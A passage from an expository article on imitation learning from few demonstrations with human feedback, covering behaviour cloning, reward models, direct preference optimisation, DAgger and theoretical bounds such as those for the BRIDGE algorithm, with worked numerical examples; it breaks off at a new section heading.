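# Imitation learning from few demonstrations with human feedback

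## How a system is taught from examples and human judgements

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recorded examples of someone performing it. Engineers don't have to program the right action for every situation or write a formula that scores how well the system has done, both of which are often harder than the task itself. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives both as reasons for using imitation learning. For example, most adults can peel a potato with a knife and recognise a good peel, but nobody has a formula for scoring one.

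Imitation learning from few demonstrations with human feedback has two stages. First, people perform the task a few times and a learning algorithm fits a rule to the recordings. Then people watch the resulting system and judge or correct what it does, and the algorithm adjusts the rule accordingly. Experiments on video games and simulated robots established this approach in 2017 and 2018. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) cites the example of ChatGPT, whose developers first trained it to imitate curated answers and then refined it with human feedback.

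Much of the interest comes from the claims that the procedure needs little human data and that the behaviour carries over to objects and situations nobody demonstrated. The first claim is hard to assess because "few" has no agreed meaning. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, write of "only" 50–200 recorded trajectories, while Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, work out one version of their method for a single demonstration.

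### Policies, trajectories and demonstrations

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing an action in a given situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a robot arm, the situation is what the cameras and force sensors register at one moment, and the action is the next small movement. For a language model, the situation is the user's request and the action is its reply.

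A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produced or, for a language model, a text that a person wrote as an example of the desired output. In the peeling experiments of Lin and colleagues, a person steered the arm with a hand controller. Ten times a second, the system recorded two wrist-camera images, the force on the knife and the arm's movement, so twenty seconds of peeling make a demonstration of 200 steps.

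### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded situation as a question and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. For $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, the algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\pi) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i),$$

where $s_h^i$ is the situation at step $h$ of demonstration $i$ and $a_h^i$ is what the demonstrator did there. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. A step where the policy gave the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a step where it gave that action 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the pressure falls where the policy had nearly ruled out what the person did. Where actions are continuous movements, engineers often minimise the squared distance between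 the predicted and demonstrated movement instead. For a language model the sum runs over the fragments of the written text, and practitioners call the procedure supervised fine-tuning.

The method can work well with ordinary recordings. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that flew down a forest trail after training on images from cameras worn by a hiker, each labelled with the hiker's walking direction. But the loss does not distinguish skilled actions from clumsy ones or cover situations the demonstrator never reached. A policy that drifts slightly off course reaches unfamiliar situations, where it makes more errors and drifts further. This compounding of errors is one consequence of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use.

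Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a score that would make the demonstrator's choices sensible, then trains a policy to do well on that score. Gammelli and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly to compare this with behaviour cloning. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's turn at each junction, so it has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might pick up that the expert preferred roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which applies to any street. But many scores fit the same driving equally well, including a score of zero for everything.

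Whichever method produced it, the policy learned from demonstrations is the base policy, and human feedback starts from there.

### Preference comparisons and the reward model

In a preference comparison, a person sees two attempts at the same task and says which is better. To learn from the answer, an algorithm needs an assumption about how answers relate to quality. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every attempt has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of preferring attempt $A$ to attempt $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

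$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose two attempts have scores of 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer the first attempt 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

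In practice the scores are what the algorithm has to find. It fits a reward model, a learned function that takes an attempt and returns a number, by minimising for each comparison

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first attempt and 1.31 if the person chose the second. In the second case, training lowers the first score and raises the second, until the second is higher. For language models, engineers usually add one small layer to an existing model to turn its final internal state into a single score, as Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on improving learned simulators with human comparisons, records a tie as 0.5, halfway between a win for one side and a win for the other.

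Robotics researchers with little data often use a much simpler model than a neural network. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the score is a weighted sum of a few known features of the trajectory, so only the weights have to be learned. This approach needs far fewer comparisons, but somebody has to choose the features beforehand, and collecting more answers won't reveal a feature that the designer left out.

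Most people who use the Bradley–Terry model acknowledge that it is a convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats it as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values come as single numbers. Because the formula gives each option one score, no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities if people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert notes that measured preferences can be inconsistent in this way. A second limit matters more for small data sets. Comparisons constrain the score only for the kinds of attempt that people saw, and several different scores may fit them equally well. If every preferred peel in the data happened to be short, a reward model could fit every judgement by scoring shortness, an error researchers call reward misidentification.

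### From comparisons to a better policy

A reward model changes nothing until something trains the policy with it. The older route is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial: the policy makes new attempts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Left alone, this tends to find behaviour that scores well for bad reasons, so engineers add a penalty for leaving the base policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the aim for a language model as

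$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base policy. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

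This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the two attempts with scores of 2 and 1 again, and suppose they are the only possible answers and the base policy produces each half the time. With $\beta=1$ the new policy produces the better one 73% of the time, and with $\beta=0.25$ it does so 98% of the time. Now suppose the base policy produces the better answer once in a thousand tries. The same $\beta=0.25$ lifts it only to about 5%, and an answer with zero probability at the start stays at zero. Feedback of this kind reweights what the base policy can already do, so the quality of the first stage limits the second.

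Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the last formula around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy. With $g(y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the logarithm of the factor by which training has made an answer more likely, it reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,g(y) + \log Z(x)\,\big].$$

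The constant $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both answers to one request, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores. It therefore cancels. What remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly on the comparisons, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,]\big).$$

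The policy starts as a copy of the base policy, so $g$ is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69, the value when each answer is given a 50% chance of being the preferred one. Each training step then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

DPO is far easier to run than reinforcement learning because the policy does not have to generate text during training. However, the data usually hold only one judgement per pair, in which case the loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens, and the policy can easily overfit a small set of comparisons. Lambert describes variants that guard against this by assuming that some labels are wrong. The loss also depends only on the gap, and in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected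 answer's falling faster. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has slightly outperformed DPO on language models in several comparisons of the two methods. One likely reason is that DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, many of them generated by other models or earlier versions of the policy.

### Comparisons, ratings and corrections

Papers use "human feedback", and often "preference", to mean three kinds of data that differ in what the person does and what an algorithm can learn from the data.

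| Kind of feedback | What the person does | What the record holds | Usual training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two attempts | One choice | Bradley–Terry loss or DPO |
| Rating | Scores one attempt, or one step of it, alone | A number or a thumbs up or down | Prediction of the number |
| Correction | Takes over control and shows the right action | New situations with the person's actions | Behaviour cloning on the enlarged data |

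The peeling study shows how loosely these terms can be used. Lin and colleagues call their second stage "preference-based finetuning", but nobody compared one peel with another. One expert rated each recorded trajectory as a whole and sorted each half-second of it into one of six thickness categories. They trained the reward model to predict a weighted sum of those ratings, using squared error rather than a Bradley–Terry model. They then trained the final policy with a form of behaviour cloning that gives more weight to highly rated moments. The design is sensible, and a single annotator with a fixed rubric keeps the scale steady, but the robot learned one person's idea of a good peel.

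An annotator who enters a number may still be making a comparison. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Training often keeps only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Ratings of individual answers can also be turned into comparisons afterwards by pairing a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

Corrections resemble demonstrations in that the person supplies actions, but the policy's mistakes determine where they are needed. Gammelli and colleagues describe systems that estimate their confidence at each step and request help when it falls below a threshold, and others in which the expert intervenes without being asked. In a related method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the policy runs by itself and the expert afterwards labels each situation it visited with the action it should have taken. Both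 methods supply correct actions in situations that the demonstrations used for behaviour cloning don't cover. They also require an expert to stay available throughout training, which Macuglia and colleagues consider often impractical.

### How much each label carries

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information, as Bıyık and colleagues point out. Ten comparisons can at best single out one candidate among 1,024. People answer inconsistently, so a comparison usually provides less than one bit. If a learner knows that two attempts differ by one point and only needs to find out which scored higher, an answer that is right 73% of the time provides about 0.16 bits. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The question splits the range of speeds in half, but it is useless because nobody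 can tell the two speeds apart. Their method therefore selects questions that a person can answer with some confidence.

A 200-step demonstration supplies 200 labelled actions, but that number somewhat overstates its advantage over a human comparison, because neighbouring steps are nearly alike and all 200 come from situations the demonstrator reached. When a person compares whole attempts, the result doesn't show which moment decided the preference, but the attempts can include behaviour that no demonstrator produced.

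### Why the two are combined

Demonstrations give a robot a usable starting point. A robot that learns from comparisons alone begins by moving aimlessly, and asking a person which of two aimless movements is better teaches it very little. Palan and colleagues observe that comparison-based methods are slow to find roughly the right score but quick to refine it, so they use demonstrations for the first step and comparisons for the second. Starting from demonstrations is also safer on a physical machine, because a policy that starts from nothing can damage the hardware before it learns anything.

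People can use judgements to ask for behaviour that the demonstrator did not show, and sometimes could not. Robot arms with many joints are awkward to steer, so a person may give a poor demonstration of a task they understand well. Zhang and colleagues compare the human judge to a sports coach, who cannot match the athlete but can still say what to improve. People also sometimes want something different from what they do themselves. Research that Bıyık and colleagues cite suggests that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, so behaviour cloning on recordings of their driving would reproduce the wrong style.

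People can judge only the attempts the policy produces, and their choice shows only which of two attempts is better, even when both are bad. How far feedback can improve the policy beyond the demonstrations therefore depends on how varied the base policy's attempts are.

### What a data count may leave out

A headline such as "learned from 50 demonstrations" may mention only part of what was needed to produce the result. Five items matter, and papers differ in which they report.

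- Demonstrations are the item that papers most often advertise. The figure may or may not include failed recordings that someone discarded.
- Human labels can far outnumber them. The 50–200 trajectories of Lin and colleagues leave out the ratings, and at two thickness labels a second a ten-second stroke carries twenty, besides its overall score. For language models, Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparison data at around $500,000.
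- Practice attempts are the policy's own runs during the second stage. Macuglia and colleagues count demonstrations and rounds of comparison separately, and each round takes two fresh attempts for one answer. That is cheap for text or in a simulator. On a real robot, someone has to reset the scene every time.
- Pre-training data sit inside any model that existed before the first demonstration. The language models of Rafailov and colleagues had already learned from a large body of text, and the peeling robot located the knife and the vegetable with SAM2, an image-segmentation model that others had trained.
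- Tuning runs are the trials that engineers make to choose settings such as $\beta$, or the weight of one kind of label against another. Each may need its own attempts and its own judgements, and a paper that describes only the final run leaves them all out.

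## What has been proved

A theorem about imitation learning usually bounds a policy's loss, which is the demonstrator's average score minus the trained policy's. Several such theorems cover behaviour cloning, and one covers cloning followed by human comparisons. Each holds for every task that meets its assumptions, including tasks that no experiment has tested. But the bounds have to allow for the worst such task, and with only a few demonstrations many of them are no lower than the largest possible loss.

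### How small errors add up

The standard analysis of compounding error comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose an attempt has $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the cloned policy chooses wrongly in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations the demonstrator meets. At worst, one wrong action takes the policy somewhere the demonstrations never went, and it earns nothing from then on. An attempt goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon H$, and going wrong costs at most $H$ points, so

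$$\text{loss} \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100 points, the maximum possible loss. A policy can lose all 100 if it always gets the first action wrong and that mistake is irreversible. Its error rate on the demonstrator's situations is still 1% if it would get the other 99 actions right. If the policy instead has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it loses about 37 points on average on a task where any mistake is irreversible.

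DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches, removes much of this growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). According to *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the expert and the current policy share control during each round, in proportions that vary between rounds. The algorithm adds the newly labelled situations to the data from all earlier rounds and trains a new policy on all of it.

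The resulting bound is roughly $\mu\varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner visits, and $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The factor $\mu$ is small when mistakes are easy to correct, such as a car drifting within its lane. If a mistake loses about one point, the bound for the same 1% and 100 steps is 1 instead of 100. If a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt, such as dropping a glass, $\mu$ equals $H$ and the advantage disappears.

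Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where a human expert supplied the actions, and on Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program did. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on both. But every 100-step practice attempt requires 100 expert actions, so a system that started from five demonstrations may finish with far more human data than those five provided.

### Longer tasks without more demonstrations

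*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent disadvantage of cloning came from how older proofs counted mistakes. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps might mean one mistake in every attempt, or one attempt in a hundred that is wrong from start to finish. The first can lose 100 points per attempt on average, while the second loses only 1. Before this result, theorists had long read the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods that keep querying the expert.

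The older proofs bound the share of wrong steps and have to allow for the worst case. Foster and colleagues bound the share of attempts that contain any mistake. The learner and the expert face the same situations until the learner first departs from what the expert would do, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is in control. A low rate of disagreement measured on the expert's attempts therefore also applies to the learner's attempts, without being multiplied.

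Behaviour cloning with the log-probability loss turns out to keep this rate low. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest total score an attempt can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm chooses among. The number of steps, $H$, does not appear. On a task that gives one point for success at the end, $R$ is 1, and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. On a task that gives a point per step, $R$ equals $H$, so the loss grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

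The result depends on three conditions. The set $\Pi$ has to include the expert's policy. Each policy should also use one rule throughout the attempt, because a separate rule for every step makes $\log|\Pi|$ grow with the number of steps and brings back the old penalty. Finally, the expert has to be consistent. If the expert's choices vary, the guaranteed loss shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and on tasks that score every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. People rarely act identically twice, so this weaker guarantee probably fits human demonstrations better.

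Foster and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every method, including those that query the expert. They constructed a task with two situations and two actions on which any learner loses at least a constant times $H/n$, even though every mistake is easy to recover from. Querying the expert therefore cannot always improve on cloning when the policy uses the same rule at every step. It can still help when each step has its own rule, or when no available policy matches the expert.

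The cloning bound guarantees little when there are few demonstrations. For example, with 10 situations and 4 actions there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, consistent policies, and the bound at 95% confidence is about $140R/n$. With fewer than 141 demonstrations it exceeds $R$ and so excludes nothing, and guaranteeing a loss below a tenth of $R$ takes about 1,400. Real tasks are usually easier than the worst case, but the theorem does little to explain how a robot can learn from 20 demonstrations.

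The claim about length held up in simulation. Foster and colleagues trained policies on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using demonstrations from experts trained by reinforcement learning. When they made the episodes longer, the normalised loss stayed the same for the robot and fell slightly for the game.

### Continuous actions

A robot arm moves by distances and angles that can take any value, so classing each action as right or wrong no longer works. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with a learner that sees $n$ exact samples of a smooth function. The learner can approximate the function to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case it has zero probability of reproducing the exact value at a new point. It is therefore wrong at every step by the count used in the earlier proofs. A useful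 theorem has to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's and account for how a small difference affects the system.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the difference can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem safe. They considered stable systems, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. For a particular family of such systems, any smooth policy whose randomness does not depend on the situation has a worst-case loss of at least

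$$C\,\min\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_n,\; 1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the scale of the error achievable on the expert's own situations with $n$ demonstrations, $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's action can change between neighbouring situations. Until the loss reaches the ceiling set by $L$ and $M$, each extra step multiplies it by 1.05. That is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200, the length of the 20-second peeling demonstration described earlier.

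The error falls slowly as demonstrations are added. In the constructed family, the error $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations equals $n^{-s/k}$, where $s$ describes how smooth the expert's policy is and $k$ is the dimension of the underlying learning problem. With $s=2$ and $k=4$, the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so offsetting 100 additional steps would take about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

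The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations alone. Each system has an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable without control, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that follows the demonstrations closely must destabilise one of the two systems. The argument does not depend on how the policy was trained, so it covers inverse reinforcement learning as well as behaviour cloning, provided the learner does not interact further with the system.

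The proof also suggests which policies might avoid the problem. Many current robot policies commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, which engineers call action chunking, or generate actions with a diffusion model, whose randomness varies with the situation. The theorem covers neither kind. In a simulation of the hard system, ordinary cloning with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands at all still beat every learned policy over long runs, which shows how artificial the system is.

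Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended path. A few nearly identical demonstrations are unlikely to meet that condition. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this growth in the worst case.

These theorems are compatible because they cover different settings. The bound from Foster and colleagues requires a set of policies from which the data can identify the expert's exact choices, as it can when the actions are words or button presses. The negative theorem covers actions that a learner can only approximate, in a system whose response it does not know. A learner that knew the response could discard every policy that destabilises the system. The negative theorem also shows only that some systems are hard, so it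 is consistent with the good results on the simulated walker, whose actions are continuous. The favourable theorem is more relevant to language models, while the relevance of the negative one to robot arms depends on how closely a real arm resembles the hard systems.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

None of these results involves human judgements. Macuglia and colleagues gave the first regret analysis of the full two-stage procedure, for an algorithm they call BRIDGE. It starts by cloning a policy from the demonstrations. It also uses the demonstrations to estimate how the world responds to actions, by counting how often each action in each situation led to each next situation.

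The algorithm then builds a confidence set of all policies whose attempts would look sufficiently similar to the cloned policy's. This set is designed to contain the expert's policy with high probability. The algorithm measures similarity with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1. For two policies that each respond to a given situation in only one way, the squared distance is the probability that an attempt reaches a situation where they would act differently.

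The algorithm asks for human feedback only after the demonstrations have narrowed the set of policies, and the feedback cannot restore a policy that the demonstrations excluded. In each round, the algorithm picks the two policies in the set whose relative merit and consequences are most uncertain. It runs each policy once, asks a person which attempt was better and refits a Bradley–Terry model. It then drops the policies that can no longer be the best.

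Macuglia and colleagues measure success by regret. Each round costs the difference between the best policy's score and the average score of the two policies tried, and $R_T$ is the sum of these costs over $T$ rounds. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$R_T \lesssim \sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{\log\!\left(1+\frac{T}{n}\right)} + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma_{\min}}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The expert has some probability of reaching each situation–action pair at a given step, and $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero one. If the expert uses some manoeuvre in only one attempt out of a hundred, $\gamma_{\min}$ is at most 0.01, and the last term is at least ten times as large as for an expert who always follows one path.

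For a fixed number of rounds, the bound tends to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. However, the theorem assumes that the demonstrations come from the best available policy, so cloning alone would be enough with unlimited demonstrations. Under that assumption, comparisons can help the learner find the demonstrator's policy but not a better one.

### The bound when demonstrations are few

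With $T=1{,}000$ rounds, which require 1,000 human answers and 2,000 practice attempts, the term containing the logarithm falls from about 68 with 10 demonstrations to about 26 with 1,000, a factor of 2.6. The term containing $\gamma_{\min}$ falls tenfold over the same range. The complete theorem, in the paper's appendix, has a further term that shrinks only with the fourth root of $n$, or by a factor of about 3.2 over this range. The complete theorem also has multipliers that the short version omits, including one that grows with the square of the number of steps.

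The confidence set matters more, because it is what carries information from the demonstrations to the comparisons. Writing $|S|$ for the number of situations and $|A|$ for the number of actions, the theorem sets its radius at

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt n}+\frac{b}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{H\left(1+\frac{2a}{\gamma_{\min}\sqrt n}\right)}\right),$$

with $a=\sqrt{4|S|\log(2|A|/\delta)}$ and $b=\sqrt{4|S|^2|A|\log(2nH/\delta)}$. For a toy problem with 10 situations, 4 actions and 20 steps, at 95% confidence and with $\gamma_{\min}$ at its most favourable value of 1, the radius works out as follows.

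| Demonstrations | Radius | Can the set exclude any policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 579 | No |
| 1,000 | 34 | No |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 1.02 | No |
| 1,040,000 | just under 1 | Yes |

No two policies can be more than 1 apart, so a set with a radius greater than 1 contains every policy. The demonstrations begin to narrow the search at a little over a million recordings, or about 1.2 million if $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.1. With fewer recordings, the guarantee that the set contains the expert's policy holds trivially, because the set contains every policy.

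Nearly all of the million demonstrations are needed because the algorithm has to learn how the environment responds. Macuglia and colleagues also analyse the case in which the algorithm knows this beforehand, as it might with an accurate simulator. The corresponding radius for the toy problem then falls below 1 at 263 demonstrations. That is still not "few", but the difference suggests that better knowledge of the environment would strengthen the guarantee much more than additional demonstrations would.

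The proof also requires the estimated world model to be reasonably accurate already, which is another weak point when data are scarce. The model's squared Hellinger errors, averaged over the expert's situations and added up over the steps, must stay below $2(H-1)/H$, which is 1.9 for $H = 20$ steps. Macuglia and colleagues expect good estimators to satisfy this condition, but a model built from ten recordings may not.

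The theorem also probably does not show that the comparisons help. If the algorithm requested no comparisons and ran the cloned policy in every round, the bound from Foster and colleagues would limit its total regret to a constant times $T/n$ for a consistent expert. BRIDGE's bound falls more slowly, as $T/\sqrt{n}$, once demonstrations greatly outnumber rounds. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them cannot show which method performs better in practice. The theorem does show that demonstrations improve the guarantee for learning from comparisons, but it remains unproved that comparisons improve on cloning.

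### BRIDGE in simulation

Macuglia and colleagues tested BRIDGE on four simulated tasks with between 2 and 30 demonstrations. In all four, its cumulative regret was lower than that of cloning alone and of a method that used only comparisons. A program, rather than people, answered each comparison using the task's true score.

| Task | Demonstrations | Steps in each |
|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped network of 5 situations | 2 | 8 |
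| 4 × 4 grid | 10 | 10 |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 20 | 50 |
| Ant, a four-legged walker | 30 | 100 |

The program used more answers than demonstrations. On the arm and the walker, it compared ten pairs of attempts in each round, so a run of 200 rounds used 2,000 answers.

The algorithm in these tests also differed from the one in the theorem. For the arm and the walker, Macuglia and colleagues generated candidate policies by making small or large random changes to the cloned policy. They replaced the Hellinger distance with the distance between the policies' average features, and they did not estimate a world model. In each round they compared the policy that currently looked best with a random alternative, because this worked slightly better than choosing the most uncertain pair.

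The radius was a tunable setting, and the text doesn't give its value. On the grid it must have been below 1, because the algorithm excluded 92% of the candidate policies with 1,000 demonstrations. The theorem's formula gives a radius of about 46 for a grid of that size, which would have excluded none. In tests on the arm, BRIDGE with a large radius performed much like the method that used comparisons alone, while a very small radius excluded the good policies, which no number of comparisons could then recover. Someone with only 20 demonstrations and no true score has no obvious way to choose a value between these extremes.

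The quality of the demonstrations made a large difference. On the grid, Macuglia and colleagues replaced some of the expert's actions with random ones and recorded what share of the candidate policies survived:

| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

With clean recordings, each increase in the number of demonstrations narrowed the search, though ten demonstrations barely narrowed it. With one action in ten replaced, going from 80 demonstrations to 1,000 made almost no difference, and with one in five replaced, the search set stayed nearly complete regardless of the number of demonstrations. The experiments therefore support the general idea behind BRIDGE, that staying near a cloned policy makes comparisons more productive, but they do not test its formal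 guarantee.

### When a learner can beat its demonstrator

BRIDGE's theorem assumes the demonstrator is optimal, yet one of the main reasons for adding human judgements is to improve on a poor demonstration. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) give a condition under which a learner outperforms its demonstrator. They adapted it from Brown and colleagues' 2020 work on automatically ranked demonstrations, and used it to explain the behaviour of DITTO, their method for adapting a language model to a few examples of a person's writing.

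The condition uses the objective from the previous section, which rewards a high score and charges a price $\beta$ for moving away from the base policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of that objective for a policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises it, $\hat\pi$ the policy the learner ends up with, and $\bar r_E$ the average true score of the demonstrations. The learner beats the demonstrator if

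$$J(\pi^*) - \bar r_E \;>\; \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The left side measures how much the best achievable trade-off improves on the demonstrations. The right side is small when the learner has come close to the best policy and moved far from the base policy. Roughly, the condition requires that the demonstrations can be improved on and that the learner has improved on them.

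In the earlier example, two possible answers score 2 and 1 and are equally likely under the base policy. With $\beta=1$, the best policy has an average score of 1.73. If the learner has found this policy, the left side of the condition is $1.62-\bar r_E$ and the right side is $-0.11$. The condition then holds for a demonstrator who gives the better answer 60% of the time, averaging 1.6, but fails for one who gives it 80% of the time, averaging 1.8. Either demonstrator could easily give the better answer in seven of ten demonstrations, so such a sample would be little help in telling which of them produced it.

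The condition is hard to check in practice because both sides depend on the true score, which nobody could write down. For any policy, $J(\hat\pi)$ equals $J(\pi^*)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Substituting this into the condition reduces it to the lemma's conclusion, that the learner's average true score exceeds $\bar r_E$. The lemma is correct and helps to show where an improvement could come from, but it cannot predict one, because anyone who knew enough to verify the condition could compare the two scores directly. Using a learned reward model instead would not solve the problem, since a model that had learned the wrong feature would give high scores to a policy that had learned the same one.

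The lemma is also in some tension with the method it is meant to explain. Shaikh and colleagues derive DITTO by assuming that the demonstrator's policy has the highest average score, so they can treat every demonstration as better than anything the model writes. If that were exactly true, no learner could do better on average. The lemma becomes useful when the assumption is false, as with a person who writes hastily or steers an awkward robot arm. Then some of the model's attempts may be better than the demonstrations, and training that always ranks them lower favors the worse behavior. Human comparisons could correct this, but the lemma does not establish how many would be needed.

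### What the proofs take for granted

The guarantee for BRIDGE assumes that the score is built from features the learner knows in advance, as in the simple reward models described earlier. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a related proof, which starts from existing comparisons instead of demonstrations. Its model of raters is more realistic in one respect, because it separates how consistently a rater chooses from how well they know the true score, and so distinguishes a careful but misinformed rater from a careless one.

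In Macuglia and colleagues' experiments with a simulated arm, BRIDGE learned quickly with features designed to match the true score, but it learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy when given general-purpose features, such as the average situation and action. The true score penalizes harsh movements based on the square of the acceleration, but two policies that differ only in how harshly they move can have the same values for the general-purpose features.

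The favourable proofs also assume that the set of available policies contains the expert's. A policy that receives only camera images cannot reproduce choices that a person based on touch, however many demonstrations it is trained on. Foster and colleagues extend their analysis to sets that lack the expert's policy, which adds an error term. They also say that their comparison of cloning with expert queries may not capture practical considerations such as this kind of mismatch. The proof for BRIDGE also assumes that its set of possible world models contains the true one.

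The theorems compare the learner with the expert under the conditions that produced the demonstrations. The starting situations come from the same distribution, and the world responds to actions in the same way. The bounds still apply when the learner starts from a position that nobody recorded, as long as that position could have come up during the recordings. A heavier knife or an unfamiliar vegetable changes how the world responds, so none of these bounds applies, however many demonstrations there are. The claim that a taught behaviour carries over to new objects and tasks therefore has to rest on experiments.

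## Simulated tasks where a program plays the teacher

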